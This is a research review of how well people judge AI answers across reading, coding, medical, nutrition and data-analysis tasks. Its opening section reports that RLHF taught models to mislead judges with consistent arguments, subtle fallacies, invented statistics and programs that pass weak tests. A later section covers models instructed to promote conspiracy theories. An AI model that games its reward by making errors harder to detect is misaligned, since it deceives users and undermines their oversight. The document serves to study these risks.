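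Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge answers from small models that are now obsolete. In the reading task, 35 freelancers received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers counted a reading answer as correct if it matched the one chosen by several people with no time limit, and a program as correct if it passed a set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

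The judges assessed outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and never saw the same question twice. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's untimed judgements of arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because judges in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

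| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in the first reading comparison and by 18.3 points in programming, while the models' correctness hardly improved. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. In the first reading comparison, the judges did worse than random guessing after the model was trained.

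The judges also did not simply become more lenient. Let w be the rise in approvals of wrong outputs and r the rise in approvals of right ones, both as percentages of all outputs. If the share of right outputs stays the same, then

w + r = rise in approval

w − r = rise in the error rate

because approving a wrong output adds an error and approving a right one removes an error. For programming, w + r is 14.3 and w − r is 14.4, so r is about zero and practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first reading comparison, w is 10.8 and r is −4.8, which means that the judges approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. These are approximations, since correctness did change a little. But a judge who had only become more lenient would have approved more of both, so the judges' sensitivity probably fell.

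Wen and colleagues looked at the arguments and the judges' comments to find out why. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which judges easily caught. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, its fallacies were subtler, and its invented evidence was more believable. One argument about academic publishing included made-up statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that judges look for first. Some passed every test a judge wrote.

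The judges made as much effort with outputs from after RLHF as with earlier ones. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the comparison, made more errors on outputs from after RLHF, so a few gullible people were not responsible for the increase. When the researchers rewarded the model for correctness instead, it became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

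The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than the reading results are. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests that stood in for human judges, and it would naturally get better at passing easy tests. Still, the tests agreed with the judges almost as well as the judges agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The judges were also not quite lay users, since most of the readers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the programmers all had experience in Python. Home users may take longer than the three minutes the readers had, but they often have no passage to check the answer against. The study therefore shows that training can make errors harder to find, but its rates should not be applied to current chatbots.

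In a later shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training on simulated outcomes reduced buyers' regret, which supports the idea that the kind of feedback matters. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied deliberate deception, which Wen and colleagues had taken care to avoid, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for it or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and those arguing against the conspiracy were not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the models that argued for the conspiracy as more informative.

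Participants showed some signs of better judgement. Arguments against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief than arguments for it, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading arguments. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, but that protection depends on whoever writes the model's instructions, which readers often can't see.

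### When people could say "I don't know"

A user can also decline to reach a conclusion, which is often best when neither they nor the AI can answer the question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less likely to do this. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

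The researchers asked about details that online text rarely mentions and chose a model whose answers to these questions were almost always wrong. Some participants could consult the model, and others had no AI. The model generated answers live in the first experiment, while participants in the later ones saw its recorded answers. Access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in a replication.

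The other three experiments (the replication counts as part of the first) also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Participants paid for accuracy earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The third and fourth experiments showed a reminder of this rule with every question, and the fourth also showed the AI's answer automatically.

| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI → AI | Correct, no AI → AI |
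|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Second | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Third | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Third | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fourth | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Fourth | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Across the three experiments, when people were not paid for accuracy, those with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. If they had used the AI only when they had no answer of their own, they should not have done worse. Some must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

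The second experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of responses were correct, so people were fairly well calibrated as a group. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 but only 10% of responses were correct. The comparison is rough, because the scale was not explicitly defined as a probability and people rated their confidence even when they declined to answer, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the scale.

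Payment helped a little. In the third experiment, people who could earn or lose money asked for the AI's advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid people, and their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%. They also declined more often, but still much less than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

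This readiness to answer was costly under the payment rule. In the third experiment, the paid group with AI declined 8% of questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents per person over six questions. The paid group without AI would have lost about 3 cents per person, and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. Following it did turn out badly, but the participants didn't know how bad the advice was. Someone whose usual chatbot is mostly right has a reason to trust its answers about a film, and several stronger models answered most of these questions correctly when the researchers tried them. The participants' high confidence is harder to defend, since they had no evidence of how accurate this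 model was on obscure visual details.

The experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in everyday use, because that also depends on how often its answers are right. If e is the share of AI answers that are wrong, then

accuracy with AI = (1 − e) × a + e × b

where a is people's accuracy after right advice and b their accuracy after wrong advice. These experiments essentially measure only b, which was about 9% without payment. Suppose, as an invented example, that a is 90%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, people using it will be right about 86% of the time. They would do worse than the 27.5% that people managed without AI only if more than about three-quarters of the advice were wrong.

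No single value of e would complete the calculation. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for research on AI errors, notes that even the best tools give some false information and that the rate varies greatly by topic. It cites a rate of only 0.6% for invented academic references when ChatGPT answered questions on scientific topics with a broad consensus. The value of b could change too, since people who often notice an AI's errors may start to doubt it. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

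### Fluent wording and invented facts

Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of style. RLHF changed both the content and the wording of the arguments that Wen and colleagues' judges read, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary the wording systematically. An experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), varied wording and accuracy separately by combining fluent or curt wording with correct or invented facts. The participants had passed a quiz on the subject, so they should have been more likely than most readers to notice the invented facts. Yet they rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong facts as highly as a curt one that gave correct facts, according to the university's research page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

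Equal ratings do not prove that people missed the errors. If fluency raised the ratings and nobody noticed the invented facts, the eloquent chatbot should have scored higher. A tie would be expected if people marked it down for its errors as much as they marked it up for its style, or if neither affected the ratings. In the first case, some participants may have spotted an error and still liked the chatbot overall. The comparison shows that factual errors may not be visible in a rating, but it does not measure the false acceptance rate.

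A conversational manner may have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. Sundar suggests that users see a reply to their specific question as tailored to it. The researchers also found that tools for verifying answers can make users more sceptical, though this is an improvement only if users mainly doubt the wrong answers.

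Chatbots could show a confidence level or a list of sources next to an answer to indicate how reliable it is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Augenstein (2026) studied both signs through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, using questions on gardening, mathematics and medicine. Both influenced people's first impressions of an answer, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. People disagreed about what an AI's stated confidence meant, and they were sceptical of medical answers whichever sign appeared.

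The interviews and survey also showed that people check some answers and not others. They considered sources crucial, but worried about whether the sources were reliable and how much work checking them would take. Illingworth asks for the original source every time, and says this takes about two minutes. That would expose an invented finding like the 27%, provided the reader opens the source and can understand it. It might not have helped in Glassman's search about twins, where the figures matched the source but did not fit her question.

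## Health and nutrition advice that people act on

Advice about symptoms or diet is a procedural output, even though it is text, because it helps only if it leads the person to do the right thing. The person follows it alone, often over weeks. Most stomach upsets pass whether or not the advice was good, and someone who gets worse may never connect this with the advice.

Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* retells an extreme case. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He had studied nutrition at college, yet apparently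 nothing in those three months made him stop. In October 2026 Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots. None made the same mistake, and Illingworth now worries more about what their answers leave out.

A single case can't show how often chatbots' health advice causes harm, and researchers rarely observe what people do with the advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, reports that experiments on self-diagnosis have mostly recorded what people intended to do, not whether they followed the advice or sought care. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines,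 health websites, forums or social media. These users were fairly cautious about acting on the advice, but the survey can't show whether the answers they acted on were correct.

### Ten medical scenarios, with and without a chatbot

In a randomised trial, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether people reach the right decision. They released the paper, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026), and gave one to each of 1,298 UK adults. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (November 2026), Flashman still described it as the largest user study of its kind.

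The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, which could use any other method and mostly used search engines. Participants had to name the likely medical problem and choose what to do about it, such as treating themselves, seeing a GP, going to an emergency room or calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The models' results below come from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and the participants' results from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

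| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a chatbot | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

The chatbot users named a relevant condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone, and significantly less often than the control group. But people act on the choice of care, and there chatbot users did as well as the control group, so the chatbots made no measurable difference to this decision. Chatbot users chose correctly only about 13 points less often than the models alone, which averaged 56.3%. Someone who always followed a model's recommendation would still have chosen wrongly in more than two-fifths of cases.

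The low rate of naming conditions does not by itself show poor judgement, because a user can't accept a correct suggestion that the chatbot never made. Let s be the share of conversations in which the chatbot suggested a relevant condition, k the share of those in which the user adopted it, and g the share of the remaining conversations in which the user named one anyway. Then

share naming a relevant condition = s × k + (1 − s) × g

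If the chatbots had suggested relevant conditions as often in conversation as they did alone (94.9% on average), users would have adopted at most 36% of those suggestions, which would show very poor judgement. If users had instead adopted every relevant suggestion, the chatbots could have made one in at most 34.5% of conversations, and the problem would be what users typed or how the models replied.

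In the trial's conversations, the chatbots sometimes gave wrong, incomplete or misleading information, and sometimes named the right condition but the participant ignored it. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the trial, said in the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that people tend to reveal information slowly rather than all at once, and that partial or irrelevant information easily distracts chatbots.

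Two participants received the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a type of stroke. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek immediate help. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark, quiet room. Following that advice could be fatal. The reply was plausible given what the second person had typed, so rereading it would not have exposed the mistake. The host who forgot to mention a nut allergy would have recognised its importance, but a patient may not know which detail of a headache matters.

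Participants read about an illness they didn't have. Real patients have more at stake and know their own medical history, but they may be in pain or frightened, and nobody has written down the relevant symptoms for them. The trial can't show which of these differences matters more.

### Newer models and the questions they ask

All three models in the trial date from 2024 or earlier, but greater medical knowledge may not solve the problem. Mahdi thinks the models already knew enough. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and asked them to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model was right 74% of the time. Newer models were no more accurate overall, although some reasoning models were better at recognising when people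 could care for themselves.

These cases were written out in full, whereas a patient may begin with a few misspelled words. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four cases that began with messages like this. One began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes, had skipped an insulin injection and was breathing strangely, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. In their first replies to this patient, all three models gave home-care advice, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines.

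In 9 of 12 first replies across the four cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Instructing them to ask a few important questions first reduced this to 0 of 12. Even with this instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply. The models did better when the danger was plain. They responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions, and when a patient mentioned an unsafe plan, such as sleeping it off, they corrected it 8 of 9 times even without the instruction.

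Early advice isn't always harmful, and some of the replies combined it with sensible questions, but a patient who feels ill may stop reading after the suggestion of toast and rice. Each model went through each case only once per condition, and the four cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, so the counts are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

Researchers also disagree about how to score such tests. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds to a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The paper shows that changing only the answer format could move a model from 0% to 100% correct on a single case. It also reports that much of the apparent weakness with everyday messages arose when somebody had to convert a free-text reply into a fixed urgency category. Patients face much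 the same task when they read a page of warnings and possibilities and have to decide whether to stay at home or go to the hospital.

Neither of these studies replicates the Oxford trial, because neither had people choose what to do. Participants did choose in a larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and compared a language model with an ordinary search engine. It also compared participants' answers with their first, unaided guesses, so it could show how often advice corrects a wrong guess or spoils a right one. The trial's registry entry describes this design but gives no results.

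People seem to like chatbots that ask for missing details. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who brought their own health questions. Participants valued being asked for missing details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, participants rated a chatbot designed to ask such questions as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. These ratings can't show whether participants made better decisions about their health.

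### Accepting answers that doctors doubted

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge a finished answer, with no conversation involved. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a long-obsolete model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten of these without knowing who had written them.

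Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, which may have made the AI answers seem more valid. When participants imagined themselves as the patient, their average willingness to follow the advice was 4.00 out of 5 for the high-accuracy AI answers, 3.85 for the low-accuracy ones and 3.68 for the doctors' answers, but these differences were not statistically significant.

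If every low-accuracy answer counts as flawed, participants rejected 13% of the flawed AI answers (H = 0.13) and 5% of the good ones (F = 0.05), so the false acceptance rate is 87%, d' is about 0.52, and c is about 1.39. They were thus less able to tell good answers from flawed ones than the *EduPanel* experts, and more lenient. This rough calculation pools all participants' responses, and Shekar and colleagues do not report a significant difference in validity ratings between the two kinds of AI answer.

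But some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. The researchers gave 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no", and classed a total of 9 or less out of 12 as low accuracy. Three "maybes" and a "yes" make 9, so an answer could fall into this class without any physician calling it wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings for the AI's answers and the doctors' did not differ significantly. The first group's ratings may therefore reflect some prejudice against AI, and the 87% figure could overstate how often people accepted bad advice.

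One of the questions shows why lay readers still have difficulty. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, in which air collects under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air around it. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". That sounds careful to someone without medical knowledge, but it leaves the patient considering an operation for the wrong problem.

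People may also judge medical advice by how much it resembles a visit to the doctor. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants in urban India compared transcripts from two chatbots. They expected medical advice to end in some treatment, and several argued a consultation without a prescription lacked value. They also considered whether the chatbot talked like their own doctors. Such standards count against a chatbot that correctly advises someone to wait.

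Lay and expert verdicts can differ widely. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which experts and non-experts judged 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete descriptions of symptoms. The two groups agreed that 31% of the answers were correct, and their verdicts matched on 34% overall. If both percentages refer to all 94 answers, the groups agreed that about 3% were wrong and disagreed on roughly two-thirds. These totals don't show which group was more lenient.

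### What lay users and experts look for

To judge advice well, people need to know what to check. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians and five people who had received dietary advice to write criteria for good AI answers to three requests, about breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease (a chronic bowel condition) and weight loss. Five mathematics teachers and five people who had received tutoring did the same for three requests for help with algebra. Participants first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after reading three AI answers.

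The table gives the average number of criteria per person on several nutrition topics. The second figure in each pair includes only criteria that people added or revised after reading the answers, so a lower second figure does not mean they dropped earlier criteria.

| Topic of the criteria | Dietitians, before → after | Lay users, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 |
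| Allergens | 1.6 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| Questions the AI should ask | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 |
| Dietary information | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 2.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 |
| Ease of understanding | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 |

Lay users initially wrote slightly more criteria about dietary information than dietitians did, but of different kinds. One lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and nutrition fact for a cereal. A dietitian wanted it to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein. Anyone can check whether an answer lists ingredients, but judging whether the cereal is a good choice requires knowing which numbers are too high or too low.

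Lay users also considered cost, plain language and layout, which matter because a diet that someone can't afford or understand won't help them. But none of the five wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe, before or after seeing the answers. When one answer about weight loss recommended diets that Szymanski and colleagues describe as potentially harmful, a dietitian responded by writing a rule that excluded the paleo diet and carb cycling. Lay users who had read the same answers asked for a calorie threshold, an explanation of which diets suit weight loss or building muscle, and tips on getting started.

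This evidence shows what people think to check but does not measure how many errors they would catch. A lay user might recognise a dangerous diet without having written a rule against it. The groups were also very small, and the lay users had all received professional help before, so they may have known more about good advice than most people.

Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about questions the AI should ask, while lay users wrote none. This may help explain why missing details do so much damage in medical conversations. Someone who doesn't expect a chatbot to ask about their health is unlikely to notice when it fails to ask about diabetes.

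In mathematics, too, lay users wrote no criteria about the accuracy of concepts or terminology. A student can often check a solution by putting it back into the equation, but it's harder to test whether an explanation will help with the next problem. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step. Szymanski and colleagues also had a language model write criteria, and these included a breakdown of the next steps. Some lay users agreed with the teacher. One wanted the AI to guide the student towards the answer before revealing the error, and another wanted it to leave the rest of the problem to the student. So lay users don't always prefer the quickest help, at least when they are judging it for someone else.

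Reading the outputs changed what everyone looked for, which researchers call criteria drift. Dietitians began with nutritional standards, then added many criteria about clarity and layout. When one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a rule that answers should say this right away. Such a change may mean that the reader has discovered something useful, or only that they have adopted the example as their standard. After reading an answer that omits a risk, a lay reader can also come to expect answers that don't mention it.

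People noticed some omissions. One lay user, for example, asked for a calorie threshold. The language models, however, mostly wrote criteria about what the answers already contained. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write detailed criteria before seeing any outputs and, where feasible, also review the outputs.

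## Data analyses checked by business staff

A marketing manager who wants to know which price will sell the most televisions can now give a chatbot a spreadsheet and ask. The AI writes code, runs it and explains the result in plain language. The manager knows the market but usually can't read the code. The effects of a decision based on the answer may take months to appear, and sales depend on so many other things that the manager may never find out if the analysis was wrong.

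*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether business staff can find the flaws in an analysis when they read only a description of it.

### Eight analyses in plain language

The participants were ten people, recruited online, who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had professional experience in programming or data science. Each participant read eight AI analyses of the same table, which held 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for an imaginary television company. They then listed the shortcomings of each analysis, including any missing steps.

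Virk and Liu wanted participants to be suspicious. On every task, they included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. They also required participants to restate the AI's method in their own words, which made skimming difficult. Everyone earned $8, and the three best performers earned another $6.

The analyses came from Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have long since surpassed. The model revised its code until it ran without error messages, then described the method and the results. Virk and Liu checked every description by hand and corrected any that were incomplete, unfaithful to the code or too hard for a non-technical reader. Participants never saw the code, so the study didn't cover flaws that only a programmer could find, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. In ordinary use nobody corrects the description, so a manager may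 read one that doesn't match what the code did.

Virk and Liu sorted the flaws by the knowledge needed to find them. Technical flaws concern data science, domain flaws concern marketing, and a third group, which this report calls general, can be found by careful reading alone. A flaw can belong to more than one group. Virk and Liu also marked a flaw as safety-critical if missing it could lead to a poor decision.

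| Task for the AI | Example of a flaw | Kind | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that help predict sales | Leaves out the delayed effects of marketing | Technical, domain | No |
| Choose the best model for predicting sales | Reports the error in a form that is hard to interpret | Technical, general | Yes |
| Find the settings that maximise sales | Tries to optimise a competitor's online advertising | Domain | Yes |
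| Find the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Technical, general | Yes |
| Explain why weeks with similar marketing sell differently | Mentions outside factors but doesn't discuss any, such as holidays | Technical, domain | No |
| Find what drives growth over several weeks | Ignores the delay between a cause and its effect | Technical | Yes |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Domain | No |
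| Estimate the effect of more promotions | Assumes that each extra promotion helps as much as the last | Technical, domain | Yes |

Participants did not reliably find any of the flaws. Only one of the ten noticed many of them, and all ten missed some of the safety-critical ones.

Virk and Liu write that participants identified 79 flaws, of which 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing and 40.7% needed neither kind of knowledge. There were probably only 54 flaws, because no whole number out of 79 gives 33.3% or 40.7%, while 39, 18 and 22 out of 54 give all three percentages. Those three counts add up to 79, so 79 is probably the number of category labels, with some flaws counted more than once.

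The percentages show that people without technical training can make valid technical objections. But the percentages also depend on how many flaws of each kind the analyses contained, so they can't establish which kind people find most easily. Six of the eight examples in the table are at least partly technical, so someone who found flaws at random would also find mostly technical ones.

The survey also doesn't give a false acceptance rate, because participants listed shortcomings instead of accepting or rejecting each analysis. Some of their objections were mistaken. One participant wanted the AI to use more data for testing its model than for training it, which would leave too little data for training. Virk and Liu don't count these false alarms, so d' is unknown.

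Some of the flaws are also debatable. When the AI looked for the settings that would maximise sales, it kept advertising and other factors within their past ranges. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because a company can spend more than it ever has before, and no participant objected to the restriction. But an analyst could defend it, because a model fitted to past data is often unreliable outside the range of that data.

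### A price range and a missing holiday

The question in the price task was how far sales would rise above average at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI calculated sales only at $1,000. That prediction may have been sound, but it doesn't show whether $900 or $1,150 would do better. Suppose the model predicted sales 3% above average at $1,000 and 8% above average at $900. An answer of 3% would be accurate for $1,000, but the company would miss most of the possible gain by relying on it. A reader can catch this error without statistics by comparing the range in the question with the single price in the answer, and five of the ten participants did.

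In the task about sales peaks, the AI explained why sales jumped on certain dates but ignored holidays. Most participants missed this, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing. Virk and Liu did not classify the flaw as safety-critical, but it could still mislead a manager into crediting a promotion with a peak that a holiday caused, and then paying for the same promotion in an ordinary week.

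The price range and the single price both appear in the text, and they conflict. No such conflict points to the missing holidays, so the reader has to remember that holidays affect sales and notice that the account never mentions them. More generally, participants flagged stated errors more often than omissions, and nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to its sales predictions.

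### Why readers miss omissions

People notice and learn from things that are present more readily than from things that are absent, a general tendency psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) measured it by having 100 people read bar charts online. Each chart compared an unnamed place with others, for example by its sources of energy. One category made up most of the unnamed place's total, and other categories were missing or nearly so.

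Half the participants saw the place next to a world average, and half saw it next to a few real countries or regions. When the researchers asked only how the place compared, 31% of responses in the world-average group and 50% in the other group mentioned something absent. When they then asked what seemed to be missing or unusually small, the figures rose to 88% and 91%.

The rise partly reflects the change of question, because a person may notice a missing bar but not think it worth mentioning. It also shows that most people can notice what is missing when they look for it and have something to compare with. The marketing professionals were also asked to list omitted steps, so a general request is evidently not enough. The chart readers could identify the missing categories by looking at the neighbouring bars, whereas the marketers had to recall the possible causes while working through an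 unfamiliar method.

Experts with firm expectations may do better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught omissions planted in clinical notes about as often as planted factual errors. This may be because physicians know what a note should contain. Fox and colleagues themselves tested AI models that check such notes against a transcript of the consultation. The models were close to chance at detecting missing facts, but much better at detecting added or altered ones. They improved when the method first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note.

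A marketer could use this approach by listing the likely causes of a sales peak before reading the AI's explanation, then checking the explanation for each one. Szymanski and colleagues recommend something similar for experts who set criteria for AI advice. The approach would help only with causes the marketer thinks of, and Virk and Liu did not test it.

### Splitting the account into steps

Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions because they appeared in the middle of paragraphs, or accepted them because they couldn't think of an alternative. To test this, they ran a second survey with 18 people who met the same criteria. Each person read four analyses as a list of numbered steps, and another four with two alternatives under each step. Nine people saw each version of each task.

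With steps alone, 8 of 9 readers succeeded on the price flaw, compared with 4 of 9 with steps and alternatives and 5 of 10 in the first survey. The steps alone made a substantial difference only for this flaw. A separate step that tests one price is hard to overlook, and the alternatives may have drawn attention away from it.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. Readers also found more flaws with steps alone when the AI chose a model and when it estimated the effect of promotions. In both cases the alternatives were technical and the flaws were simpler. When the AI chose a model, one alternative came close to identifying the flaw by suggesting a measure of the percentage of variation in sales that the model explains. Readers often made little use of such hints, and two complained that the alternatives were too technical or too concerned with method.

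On four tasks, people found many more flaws when they saw alternatives: adding variables, maximising sales, comparing similar weeks and explaining peaks. These flaws were not directly related to the alternatives shown. Seeing other options may have prompted people to think harder in general, but Virk and Liu treat this as early evidence.

The samples are too small for firm conclusions. If steps made no difference, a gap at least as large as 8 of 9 against 5 of 10 would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The corresponding figure for the gap between the two versions in the second survey is 13%. The price result also stands out from many possible comparisons, and the largest of many differences tends to exaggerate the true effect. The second survey used newly generated analyses and different people as well as a different layout. Some readers made much better use of the alternatives than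 others, and neither their professional experience nor the time they spent explained why.

A newer study of spreadsheets also found only a small benefit. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that paused after each step with one that made all its changes and then summarised them. Sixteen people with Excel experience used both. They detected an average of 2.12 problems per session with the stepwise agent and 1.75 with the other, including problems that the tool itself pointed out. They met about half of the task requirements with either agent (53% and 50%).

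People who used the stepwise agent explained what it had done more fully, just as Virk and Liu's readers described the method more completely when they saw steps. Understanding a method well enough to describe it is evidently easier than judging whether it suits the question. One spreadsheet user trusted the stepwise agent more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, which could cancel some of the benefit.

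*MUSE* (2026) reports a user study of a tool for supervising data science agents. Participants tended to act on warnings that came with a clear fix, but more often left a warning unresolved when it required them to judge what the data meant in their field.

### How researchers check code for their own data

People who can run the code have more ways to check an analysis. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses a summer 2025 survey of researchers, mostly at American universities. Each described one recent task and how they had judged the AI's output. They knew their data and had a median of six years' programming experience, so they were much better equipped than the marketers. The table gives the share of 506 usable accounts that mention each check.

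| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a chart | 16.2% |
| Using knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Running automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking another person to review it | 2.0% |

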